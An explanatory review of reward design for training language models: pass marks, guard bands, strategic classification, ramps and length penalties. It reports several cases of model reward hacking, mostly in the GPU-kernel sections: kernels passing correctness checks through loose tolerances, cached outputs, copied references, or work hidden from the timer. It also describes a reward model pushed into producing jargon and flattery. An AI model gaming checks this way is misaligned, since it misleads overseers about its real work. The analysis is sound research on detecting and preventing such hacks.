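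A kernel that uses the allowance has done adequate but minimal work if the benchmark's designer accepts the error. Benchmarks have different rules on lower precision, so the same kernel can be a sensible optimisation on one and a violation on another. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) sets both *a* and *r* to 0.01, and notes that such a wide tolerance leaves room for low-precision optimisations. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, lists calculating in 16 bits and converting the result to 32 among the exploits observed, but permits it if the input and output data types match and the result meets a tight tolerance. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) adopted a stricter rule partway through its run, under which lower precision counts only if the kernel also passes a separate robustness check.

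Other kernels pass without doing the required computation. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an all-zero output passes on 4 of 60 problems in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. One of these is a softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 elements, so a correct element averages about 0.0000025, far below the tolerance of 0.01 at the precision used.

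Two model-written kernels passed the check because of this gap. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 elements, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. A typical element was about 0.001, 384 times too large but only a tenth of the tolerance. The benchmark recorded a 1.7x speed-up for this kernel, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other kernel filled in 0.3% of its output and scored a 283x speed-up, which is physically impossible for that operation.

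Both kernels came from ordinary sampling, with no training on the benchmark's score. They show that a model can produce such hacks unprompted, which is enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them, but they are not evidence that training causes them. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a case during training, in which kernels stored an earlier output and returned it for new inputs. The correctness check should have caught them, but in a few cases the old output was close enough to the right one to pass.

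Tightening the tolerance removes only part of the problem. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compares KernelBench's original check with a stricter verifier on 2,638 kernels. Of these, 1,487 passed the original check but failed the stricter verifier, and 1,263 still passed KernelBench's check under its tightened tolerance. Most of the original 1,487 false passes had little to do with where the tolerance was set, since 958 of them failed a test that involves no tolerance.

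A tight tolerance also rejects valid kernels. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), reducing the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 cut GPT-5.5's measured correctness on the benchmark's first level from 99% to 83%. Valid kernels may add numbers in a different order from the reference, and over a million numbers the rounding error from this alone is about 0.00012.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) measures false passes by corrupting correct outputs in 17 ways. At most 2.1% of the corrupted outputs passed its tolerance check in one setting and 7.0% in another. Those rates are low, but the corruptions were fixed in advance, whereas an optimiser keeps whichever errors pass.

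### Kernel speeds before and after training

The closest thing to a before-and-after distribution comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels. They report how many of its kernels were correct and at least 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times as fast as the reference. Subtracting neighbouring figures gives the share in each band, here for KernelBench's second level, where each problem combines several operations:

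| Speed relative to reference | Share of all kernels before RL | Share of all kernels after RL | Share of kernels at 1× or faster, before | Share of kernels at 1× or faster, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2 times | 3.2% | 26.0% | 36% | 57% |
| 1.2 to 1.5 times | 3.8% | 15.0% | 43% | 33% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 1.4% | 3.5% | 16% | 8% |
| 2 times or more | 0.4% | 1.5% | 5% | 3% |

Every band grew, but the slowest band grew about eightfold, while the others grew between two and four times. Selection without ranking would have multiplied every band by the same factor. Liu and colleagues call the pattern "lazy optimization". In their example, the model wrote a kernel for one simple summation and left the expensive operations to the standard library, so its own code took up 0.014% of the running time. They counted kernels as incorrect when they detected cheating, so the table mostly describes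 minimal work without cheating.

The reward was graded, with no pass mark at the reference speed, so a pass mark can't explain the crowding. A correct kernel earned 1 plus its speed-up, capped at 3, and the final version added a bonus of up to 1 for the share of running time spent in the model's own code. Without the bonus, an incorrect kernel earned 0, a correct one at the reference speed earned 2, and a further 20% of speed added only 0.2. The most likely explanation is that small improvements were easy to find and large ones were rare.

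Training may not have created the crowding. In an off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B, 57% of the kernels at least as fast as the reference were also in the slowest band. The "before" model had first learned to imitate kernels from GPT-5, whose figure is 39%, so its starting mix may have been unusually good. On the first level, where each problem is a single operation, the slowest band's share rose only from 12% to 19%. Both before and after training, more than half of the kernels on that level that were at least as fast as the reference were at least twice as fast. AutoTriton, an earlier model trained only for correctness, had 70% in the slowest band on the second level. A high share is expected if speed earned no reward, but the comparison is weak evidence without a figure from before AutoTriton's training.

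Researchers also disagree about what to call this behaviour. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on another model trained to write kernels, classes fusing only the simple operations as reward hacking. If the kernel is correct and a little faster, "minimal work" is a better description. Copying the reference implementation is a hack, and the Kevin team saw a smaller model do this often. They suggest that when a model can't write a correct kernel, the copies are the only outputs in the group that earn a reward, so GRPO strongly reinforces them, as it does any rare pass. The team switched to a more capable starting model, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

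### An experiment that would measure crowding

None of these studies plots a language model's scores above a training threshold before and after training. An experiment could start with one model and a task that a program can score on a continuous scale. Researchers would train separate copies with pass marks of 60, 70 and 80, and another on the raw score. They would sample thousands of answers to unseen prompts before and after training, plot the scores, and have people grade some of the answers without seeing the scores.

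If training does nothing but select for passing answers, the share of answers in every score band above the pass mark should grow by the same factor. If something also pushes against higher scores, answers should pile up just above the mark, and those far above it should become a smaller share of the passes. If the pile moved when the mark was changed, that would rule out the possibility that scores around 70 are just the easiest to reach. Training another copy of the model that starts with an average score of 80 would show whether anything pulls scores back down. If the human grades fell while the program's scores held steady or rose, the model would have found a hack.

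GPU kernels would suit this experiment well because a program can measure their errors exactly. In HPCAgent-Bench, correct kernels had errors of at most 3.8% of the limit in the benchmark's whole-output check, so it would be easy to see if training pushed errors up towards that limit.

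## Margins: setting the pass mark higher than needed

If training tends to leave outputs just past the pass mark, a simple response is to raise the mark. A designer who needs summaries worth at least 70 could reward only those that score 76 or more. The six-point gap between the required level and the pass mark is called a margin.

A margin can protect against random grader error and against score increases that don't reflect better outputs. The right size depends on which problem the designer is worried about.

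### Guard bands

Inspectors who measure manufactured goods have long had the first problem, because every measurement contains some error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's (OIML) reproduction of the guide JCGM 106, sets out the standard treatment. It separates the tolerance limit, which applies to an item's true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to its measured value. The interval between the two is called a guard band.

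Without a guard band, an item that measures right at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side of it. Adding a guard band moves the acceptance limit inward, which produces fewer false passes and more false fails. A common default is a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the measurement error when the measurement is the only information available.

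Suppose the true quality of the untrained model's summaries averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the grader adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4. The default guard band is then eight points, which puts the pass mark at 78.

| Pass mark | Chance that a summary worth 68 passes | Chance that a summary worth 74 passes | Share of passes truly below 70 | Share of summaries worth 70 or more that fail |
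|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 31% | 84% | 45% | 24% |
| 76 | 2% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| 78 | 0.6% | 16% | 5% | 81% |

With a pass mark of 70, nearly half of the summaries that pass and would be reinforced in training are inadequate. A six-point margin rejects most of these, but it also rejects more than two thirds of the adequate summaries.

The guide puts the risk of a false pass at no more than 2.3% with the default guard band. That figure assumes a bell-shaped error and no prior knowledge of the item. But we know in advance that good summaries from the summariser are rare, so a high score is often partly luck. A summary that scores exactly 78 has a 13% chance of having a true score below 70.

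The margin can also go the other way. OIML gives the example of police who measure speeds with a standard uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure a driver is speeding before they issue a ticket. With a limit of 100 km/h, they should ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more, so some speeding drivers get no ticket. The right direction depends on which mistake does more harm. In training, a false pass reinforces a bad output and a false fail wastes a good one. This usually favours a higher mark, though less clearly when good outputs are scarce.

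Better measurement is an alternative to a wider margin. If the grader scored each summary four times and its errors were independent, averaging the scores would halve the noise to 2 points. The guard band would shrink to 4 points, and a summary worth 74 would pass 50% of the time instead of 16%.

Neither remedy deals with an error that the grader repeats. The guide assumes that the inspector has already corrected for every significant systematic error, but a grader that always overrates a certain phrase is making a systematic error that nobody has corrected. The guide also says that wrong decisions are more common when a process produces many items close to the limit. Factories don't usually aim for the limit, but an optimiser may well end up there.

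### How far it pays to fake

Research on strategic classification deals with people who deliberately change what is measured about them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school admitted children based on the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with unread ones.

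The model is a game with two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change a person's features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their original features, while Contestant wants acceptance at the lowest cost. Contestant therefore changes the features only if acceptance is worth more than the change costs, and Jury has to account for this when choosing its rule.

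Suppose that faking one point takes effort equal to 0.05 of the value of a pass, so that up to 20 points are worth faking. If the pass mark is 70, anyone whose true score is above 50 can pass. Raising the mark to 90 restores the right decisions, because only people whose true score is at least 70 can reach 90 by faking 20 points or fewer. In general, the mark should rise by the largest number of points worth faking.

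The higher mark makes the decisions correct, but candidates between 70 and 90, who used to pass without faking anything, now have to fake the points they lack. For a candidate at 71, this takes effort worth 0.95 of a pass. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, call the total effort of qualified people the "cost of strategy". In their example, people qualify at 50, scores are whole numbers, and faking each point takes effort worth a third of a pass. A mark of 52 gives perfect accuracy, but people at 50 and 51 have to fake points to pass even though their original scores already showed they were qualified.

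This drawback disappears if nobody's true score lies in the gap. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that look for the boundary with the widest clear space between qualified and unqualified people, and finds that such a boundary is closely linked to honest behaviour. If the space is wide enough, qualified people pass as they are and unqualified people are too far from the boundary to bother gaming it. The summariser's scores have no such space. The paper also calls this space a margin, but it is a property of the data, whereas the designer chooses the margin on a pass mark.

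Most real scores combine several features, and some are easier to fake than others. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, give a formula for this case. Let the score be a weighted sum of features with non-negative weights $w_j$, let raising feature *j* by one unit cost $\alpha_j$, and let a pass be worth *v*. If the right mark without faking is *b*, the right mark with faking is

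$$b_s = b + v \max_j \frac{w_j}{\alpha_j}$$

The ratio $w_j/\alpha_j$ is the number of points that one unit of effort adds through feature *j*. Someone who fakes will put all their effort into the feature with the highest ratio, so that feature alone sets the margin. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for each cited source and 3 points for each heading, and that the effort of adding a source is equal to 0.05 of the value of a pass, while the effort of adding a heading is equal to 0.1. A pass is then worth the effort of adding up to 20 points through sources or 30 points through headings, so the pass mark has to rise by 30 points. Adding one easily faked feature to a score can therefore require a wider margin for everyone.

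With the shifted mark, the decisions after faking match those the original rule would have made on honest features. Everyone who fakes lands exactly on the new boundary, the same crowding that a precise grader and a rising cost produce in the summariser.

The formula depends on knowing the cost of faking a point. If each point cost 0.1 of the value of a pass instead of 0.05, only 10 points would be worth faking, and a mark of 90 would shut out qualified candidates between 70 and 80. If each point cost 0.025, unqualified candidates from 50 upwards could still get in. Some evidence suggests that rough estimates may be good enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function they assumed was only roughly right. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

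The efficient method of Hardt and colleagues relies on "separable" costs, where the cost of a move is a value for the destination minus a value for the starting point, or zero if that is negative. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this assumption unrealistic because it implies that, between any two sets of features, moving in at least one direction must cost nothing. The assumption is mild for a single score, since it is easy to make a summary worse on purpose. It is harder to defend when an output has many features and each takes work to change. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable in the worst case.

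### When the effort is partly real

All of this assumes that effort changes only the score. A student who pays for lessons may also learn something, and Shrivastava and colleagues model this by making people more likely to be qualified when they raise their features. For a single score, they prove that the best pass mark then lies between the original mark and the fully shifted one.

A stricter mark can also change what people do to reach it. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates strategic behaviour sets stricter thresholds, and that these lead more people to improve instead of manipulating. In the earlier example with a threshold of 70, where manipulation was easier but added fewer points, applicants from 48 to 66 improved and those from 66 to 70 manipulated. Raising the threshold to 80 moves both ranges up by 10. An applicant at 68, who used to manipulate, is now far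 enough below the threshold to improve instead. An applicant at 72, who used to pass without doing either, now improves too.

But the higher threshold also makes some applicants behave worse. Applicants between 48 and 58 stop improving because a pass is now out of reach, and those between 76 and 80, who used to pass honestly, start to manipulate. Whether the change is worth making depends on how many applicants are in each range, and on whether manipulation can add fewer points than improvement can.

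### Over-defence

A margin against faking does harm when nobody fakes. If a designer raises the pass mark from 70 to 90 and candidates don't inflate their scores in response, everyone between 70 and 90 fails despite being good enough. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-defence. It also describes the opposite fault, under-defence, in which people manipulate more than the designer expected and get past the margin.

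Their explanation is that psychological biases may lead people to give up a worthwhile manipulation because the effort feels larger than the gain, or to put in too much effort because they overestimate a small chance of success. A language model in training can depart from the theory without these biases, because it can exploit a trick only after it has sampled one. At the start of training there may be no faking, so a margin sized for a fully informed opponent only rejects good work. Later, if the model finds a trick that the designer didn't account for, the same margin may be too small.

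The margin therefore shouldn't be fixed permanently on the basis of theory. A designer can have people grade a sample of passing outputs during training. If these outputs are far better than required, the pass mark is probably too high, and if many are below the required level, the mark isn't screening out inadequate outputs.

### Random pass marks

The designer can make the pass mark uncertain instead of raising it. Braverman and Garg study rules under which each score has some probability of passing, and this probability rises slowly enough with the score that faking never leaves a candidate better off. If faking a point takes effort equal to 5% of the value of passing, each extra point should raise the chance of passing by no more than 5 percentage points. A pass mark drawn at random between 60 and 80 meets this condition. A candidate at 65 passes a quarter of the time, and faking five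 more points would raise the chance to a half, but the effort would cancel out the gain.

Braverman and Garg judge a rule by its accuracy minus the effort candidates spend on faking. They prove that, under fairly general conditions on how much effort faking takes, some rule that gives nobody a reason to fake does best. To compare the two remedies on this measure, suppose there are 100 candidates at each point of the scale. With a fixed mark of 90, every decision is right, but the 2,000 candidates between 70 and 90 spend effort worth half a pass each on average, a total loss of 1,000. With the random mark, nobody spends any effort, but a quarter of the 2,000 decisions between 60 and 80 are wrong, a loss of 500.

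Random pass marks also work when the mark can't be set any higher. Suppose there are only two possible scores and half the population starts with each. Only those who start with the higher score are qualified, and moving up takes effort worth half as much as passing. No fixed mark does better than 50% accuracy, because everyone at the lower score moves up as soon as the higher score is required. Passing people with the lower score half the time removes their reason to move up and gives 75% accuracy. Many scores used in training have a ceiling like this. For example, a program can't pass more than all of its tests.

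*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for attackers such as spammers and fraudsters, whose aims the defender doesn't know. Its model has no stable outcome unless both sides randomise. The defender can give each message a detection probability, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and flag the message if its probability is at least that number.

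Random pass marks have serious drawbacks when used for decisions about people. They work only if the examiner commits to them. Once nobody fakes, the examiner would make fewer mistakes with a fixed pass mark of 70, but candidates who expect this switch will start faking again. The law may also require identical results for applicants with identical features. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which random rules do better than fixed ones. It acknowledges that regulation may limit their use and suggests that the regulation may need rethinking.

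Neither drawback matters much in training, where the designer writes the code that picks the pass mark at random and no output has a right to equal treatment. But in training too, if honest work takes at least as much effort per point as faking, a rule that makes faking not worth the effort does the same to honest work. Since training responds to average reward, a pass mark drawn at random between 60 and 80 has the same effect on average as a graded score that rises steadily from 0 at 60 to 1 at 80, but the draw adds noise.

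### What a higher mark does to training

In the cost model, where each extra point of quality is harder to gain than the last, a moderate margin raises true quality, as the designer intends. With grader noise of 4, raising the pass mark from 70 to 76 raises the summariser's best choice of true quality from about 76 to about 81.5. The outputs still cluster near the new mark.

Too large a margin fails because the summariser gives up, which happens at any mark above 90 even with an exact grader. Noise lowers this limit, because the summariser must then aim several points above the mark to be reasonably sure of passing. At a noise of 4, the limit is about 83. The eight-point guard band keeps the mark below that limit, but the 20-point margin from the faking example does not.

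A high pass mark can stop training even when better work takes no extra effort, because passes become too rare to find. The table below assumes an exact grader and 16 summaries per group. Its last column adds a hack that appears in one in 1,000 summaries and always scores above 90.

| Pass mark | Honest passes per 1,000 summaries | Groups containing an honest pass | Hacks as a share of all passes |
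|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 22.8 | 31% | 4% |
| 76 | 4.7 | 7% | 18% |
| 80 | 1.4 | 2% | 43% |
| 90 | 0.03 | 0.05% | 97% |

At a pass mark of 80, about 98% of groups contain no honest pass. Each group would need about 270 summaries, instead of 16, to contain one as often as groups of 16 do at a pass mark of 70.

The last column shows a more serious problem. A hack that always scores above 90 clears all of these marks, so raising the mark removes honest passes without removing the hack. Since a pass/fail reward reinforces all passes equally, training at a mark of 90 would mostly reinforce the hack. Such a hack takes no more effort to reach a higher score, so the shift formula puts no limit on how far a score is worth faking, and no margin is wide enough. Many of the GPU kernels that wrongly passed KernelBench's check were like this, since most of them still passed after its tolerance was tightened.

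A margin works better against tricks that can add only a limited number of points. Suppose a flattering opening adds five points to any summary's score. With a pass mark of 75, a summary that uses the opening has to be truly worth 70 to pass, so the margin restores the required level. But an honest summary now has to be worth 75. Before training, summaries with the opening would pass 3.7 times as often as those without it, up from 2.9 times at a mark of 70. The margin therefore keeps up the quality of the summaries that pass, but it also makes the flattery spread faster.

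Raising the mark in stages eases the shortage of passes. Once training at 70 has made nearly all summaries pass, and if the passing summaries keep their original proportions, about 6% score above 80. If the designer then raises the mark to 80, around six groups in ten contain a pass, compared with one in fifty at the start. But this does nothing about hacks. Any hack that passed at 70 has become more common along with the honest passes, and it makes up a larger share of what passes at 80. The designer would have to look for hacks before each rise.

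### Margins between preferred and rejected answers

The word "margin" has another meaning in the training of reward models, the learned graders that score outputs according to human preferences. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has preferred one to the other. Write $r_c$ for the score it gives the chosen answer and $r_r$ for the score it gives the rejected one. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, subtract a margin *m* from the difference:

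$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

If the chosen answer already scores one point higher than the other answer, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the two scores further apart. GPT-4 labelled how much better each chosen answer was, on a four-step scale from negligibly to distinctly better, and these labels determined the margin *m*. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on one test set, and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had labelled.

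These are small gains in how well the grader ranks answers. A preference margin applies during the grader's training and doesn't set a score that outputs must reach. The two kinds of margin can still interfere with each other. If a preference margin stretches the grader's scores, a pass mark chosen on the old scale no longer corresponds to the same quality, so the designer has to set it again.

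## Graded scores in place of a cut-off

A higher pass mark makes passes rarer, and a model learns nothing from a group of outputs that all fail. A graded score avoids this by giving partial credit, so training can reinforce the better of two inadequate summaries.

OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers who fine-tune the company's models, recommends that graders produce "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", on a scale from 0 to 1. It explains that a score that rises gradually as answers improve gives the optimiser more information about which changes matter. In one example, a model has to call a function with the right arguments. An exact text match gives 0 to a call that submits 1 where the reference has 1.0, or that abbreviates the name of a state. A similarity score would give partial credit, and so could a second model that compares the meanings. The guide also warns about reward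 hacking, and suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts to detect it.

OpenAI is withdrawing the product. It plans to shut down graders for evaluation on 30 November 2026, and existing customers won't be able to create new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. The notices don't retract the advice.

### Ramps and S-curves

A ramp pays nothing below one score, full marks above another, and a proportional share in between. On a ramp from 60 to 80, a summary that scores 65 earns 0.25 and one that scores 70 earns 0.5. An S-curve does the same without corners. For example,

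$$R(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-70)/5}}$$

pays 0.02 at a score of 50, 0.5 at 70 and 0.98 at 90. It is bounded, which means that the reward never exceeds 1 however high the score goes. The 5 sets the width, and a smaller number would bring the curve closer to a step at 70.

How far an optimiser raises its score depends on the slope of the reward, which is the extra reward for one more point. In the cost model, reaching a score of *s* costs (*s* − 50)²/1600, so one more point costs (*s* − 50)/800. The optimiser keeps raising its score while the slope is greater than this cost.

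| Score | Slope of ramp, 60 to 80 | Slope of ramp, 60 to 90 | Slope of S-curve | Slope of *s*/100 | Cost of one more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 65 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 70 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 75 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 85 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.044 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.056 |

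With an exact grader, the summariser scores 70 under a step at 70. A ramp from 60 to 80 raises its score to 80, because each point up to 80 adds enough reward to justify the effort and points beyond that add none. Summaries therefore gather at 80, as they did at the pass mark of 70. On a ramp from 60 to 90, the reward for an extra point stops justifying the effort at about 76.7, before the top. The S-curve gives almost the same result, 76.6. A plain reward of *s*/100 gives 58, which is 12 points worse than the step.

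So the effect of a smooth reward depends on how steep it is relative to the cost, not on its smoothness. A reward that runs from 0 to 1 can rise by only 1 in total, and spreading that rise over more points makes it shallower. To get the summariser past 70, the slope at 70 has to be more than 0.025, so a straight ramp has to be narrower than 40 points. An S-curve centred on 70 with a width of 15 instead of 5 would leave the summariser at 62.5. The plain score is also too shallow, and multiplying it by four would raise its result from 58 to 82.

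If training can only reweight the outputs that the reference model already produces, a threshold reward with a KL penalty leaves the proportions among the passing outputs fixed, while a graded reward changes them. With β = 0.125, the ramp from 60 to 80 multiplies the ratio of summaries that score 80 to summaries that score 71 by about 37.

| Reward | Best score in the cost model | Average score after reweighting, β = 0.125 |
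|---|---|---|
| Step at 70 | 70.0 | 73.4 |
| Ramp from 60 to 80 | 80.0 | 75.5 |
| Ramp from 60 to 90 | 76.7 | 68.4 |
| S-curve centred on 70 | 76.6 | 73.2 |
| *s*/100 | 58.0 | 58.0 |

The ramp from 60 to 80 still does best, with about 30% of summaries scoring above 80, compared with 6% under the step. But 15% now score below 70, compared with about 1% under the step, because a 65 earns partial credit. The ramp from 60 to 90 does worse than the step here, although it did better in the cost model. On that ramp, a 75 earns only half a mark, too little to offset its rarity, and 28% of summaries stay below 60. A designer who cares mainly about avoiding bad summaries might therefore prefer the step, provided enough summaries pass during training.

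Summaries that earn a reward are easier to find with a ramp than with a step. Before training, 16% of summaries score above 60, where the ramp starts, so 94% of groups of 16 contain at least one that earns some reward. With the step at 70, 31% of groups do.

### What normalisation does to the slope

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so the slopes it uses differ from those in the table. Under the plain reward of *s*/100, summaries whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points have rewards with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 raises the slope from 0.01 to 0.1 per point, enough to outweigh the downside of gaining another point anywhere on the scale. The scores of the summariser that stopped at 58 would then keep rising for as long as their standard deviation stayed at 10 points. Multiplying the reward by four would make no difference, because the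 standard deviation would also be four times larger.

This works only if the penalty is separate from the reward, as GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model is. If the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward, such as one for length, the division scales both by the same factor and the balance stays at 58.

Normalisation also makes the slope depend on how close the scores in a group are. If half the summaries score 90 and half score 91, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half scored 60 and half scored 90. A graded score therefore usually still provides a training signal, but late in training that signal may be mostly grader noise, which is one argument for coarser rewards.

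### Gradual length penalties

Length limits are a common place for ramps. Training usually cuts answers off at a maximum number of tokens, and a designer may give every such answer a low reward, even where the reasoning was sound but unfinished. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, softens this cliff. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the method adds a penalty that depends on the answer's length |*y*|:

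$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \text{if } |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A right answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5, and one at the limit earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns. Each extra 100 tokens on the ramp lowers the score by about 0.024, so using them raises the expected score if they increase the chance of a right answer by more than 1.2 percentage points.

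DAPO trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding one technique at a time, and tested it on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Leaving cut-off answers out of the update raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, which is evidence that a flat penalty for those answers does harm. Adding the gradual penalty later raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. This is weaker evidence that the gradual penalty helps, because the competition has only 30 problems and the order of the techniques may have affected each one's gain.

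GRPO's normalisation can magnify even a small penalty from a gentle ramp. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right, and only one runs past the start of the ramp, by 116 tokens. Its penalty is only 0.03, but its advantage is −3.87, the same as for a single wrong answer among fifteen right ones. The full DAPO method avoids this case because it discards groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a version of the penalty with an adjustable slope and a floor that stops it from cancelling the whole reward.

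Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, use a graded penalty to teach a model to keep to a length that the user requests. They add an instruction to each question to think for a given number of tokens *n*\*, and then reward an answer of *n* tokens with

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With their setting of α = 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. A right answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. The penalty applies in both directions, so a model that could solve the problem in 500 tokens still earns more by filling out a budget of 2,000.

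A second stage of training treats the budget as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Here "clip" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. If α is still 0.0003, the score for a right answer falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a range of 3,333 tokens centered on the budget. A right answer gets 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens under budget, 0.5 if it is exactly on budget, and 0 if it is at least 1,667 tokens over. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length.

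GRPO never differentiates the reward function, so a hard cut-off still gives it a signal whenever a group contains right answers on both sides of the cut-off. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that GRPO needs a gradual penalty here because a hard cut-off would not pass on a gradient. The gradual penalty does help when every right answer in a group is over budget. A hard cut-off then gives the whole group 0, whereas the gradual penalty still separates right answers less than 1,667 tokens over from the rest.

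The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model kept close to its budgets on average, with a mean error of about 3% on mathematics and 20–40% on other subjects. Answers that are too long can cancel out those that are too short in the mean error, but not in the root-mean-square error, which was 18% on mathematics and fell to 10% with further training. The version trained on maximum lengths was as accurate as the same model trained without a length target, and the version trained on exact lengths was about 1% less accurate. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than a method that enforces a budget when the model is in use, partly by cutting its reasoning short. Aggarwal and Welleck didn't train a model with a hard cut-off in the reward, so the results show that a ramp works but not how much the slope contributed.

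Others have adopted the design. The Korean company NAVER trained a reasoning model with the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and then with the maximum-length reward for about 100, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). However, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that length penalties under GRPO tend to make accuracy collapse suddenly as answers get shorter, often early in training. One remedy it describes is to apply the penalty only to questions that the model already answers correctly often enough.

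### Capping large speed-ups

For GPU kernels the natural graded score is the speed-up over a reference program, which has no obvious upper limit. In the early training runs for *CUDA-L1*, 82 of 250 kernels exploited a flaw in the timing. They moved work onto parallel streams that the timer ignored, and the apparent overall speed-up was 18 times. Rewards that large can dominate an update. The developers therefore standardised each reward and clipped the result:

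$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},\; -1.5,\; 1.5\right)$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They wanted to stop training from favouring any single high-reward solution too strongly, whether or not it was legitimate. They chose 1.5 on the grounds that a 1.5-times speed-up is already a significant achievement. But in the formula, 1.5 is a number of standard deviations above the mean, which may correspond to a very different speed-up.

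Suppose μ is 1.2 and σ is 0.8, so the cap is a speed-up of 2.4 times. In a group of 16 kernels, fourteen run at the reference speed, one is really twice as fast, and one appears 18 times as fast because of a hack.

| Kernel | GRPO advantage without the cap | GRPO advantage with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| At reference speed | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| Twice as fast, honest | −0.03 | +2.11 |
| 18 times as fast, hack | +3.87 | +3.10 |

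Without the cap, the hack's reward raises the group average so much that the honest improvement falls slightly below it. The cap brings the honest improvement back above average, but training still reinforces the hack most strongly. If the hack were the only kernel in the group whose reward differed from the rest, its advantage would be 3.87 with or without the cap, because GRPO standardises the clipped rewards again.

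The final CUDA-L1 kernels were 3.12 times as fast as the reference on average, with a median of 1.42. The developers had also corrected the timing and added a second model that used a database of known hacks to inspect suspicious jumps in reward. Their comparisons don't include a run without the smoothing, so its contribution to the result is unknown.

### An S-curve for a learned grader

The best direct test of a bounded reward comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, who trained chat models against a learned reward model. Their method, Preference as Reward, compares the score *r* of the model's answer with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of an answer that the reference model gave to the same prompt:

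$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. The slope is steepest, at 0.25, when the two answers score the same, which is roughly where training starts. It falls to 0.20 when the new answer is one point ahead, 0.10 at two points and 0.02 at four.

Fu and colleagues first trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO, an older method that uses a second network to predict reward. After one pass through the training data, they had another language model compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length. The model trained with Preference as Reward won 70.8% of the comparisons, while the model trained on raw scores won 0.1%. The raw-score model's scores had kept rising as its answers got worse. It answered one request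 for presentation slides with a string of meaningless aerospace jargon. In a similar run on other data, a reply praised Caribbean holidays at length without giving the price comparison that the user wanted.

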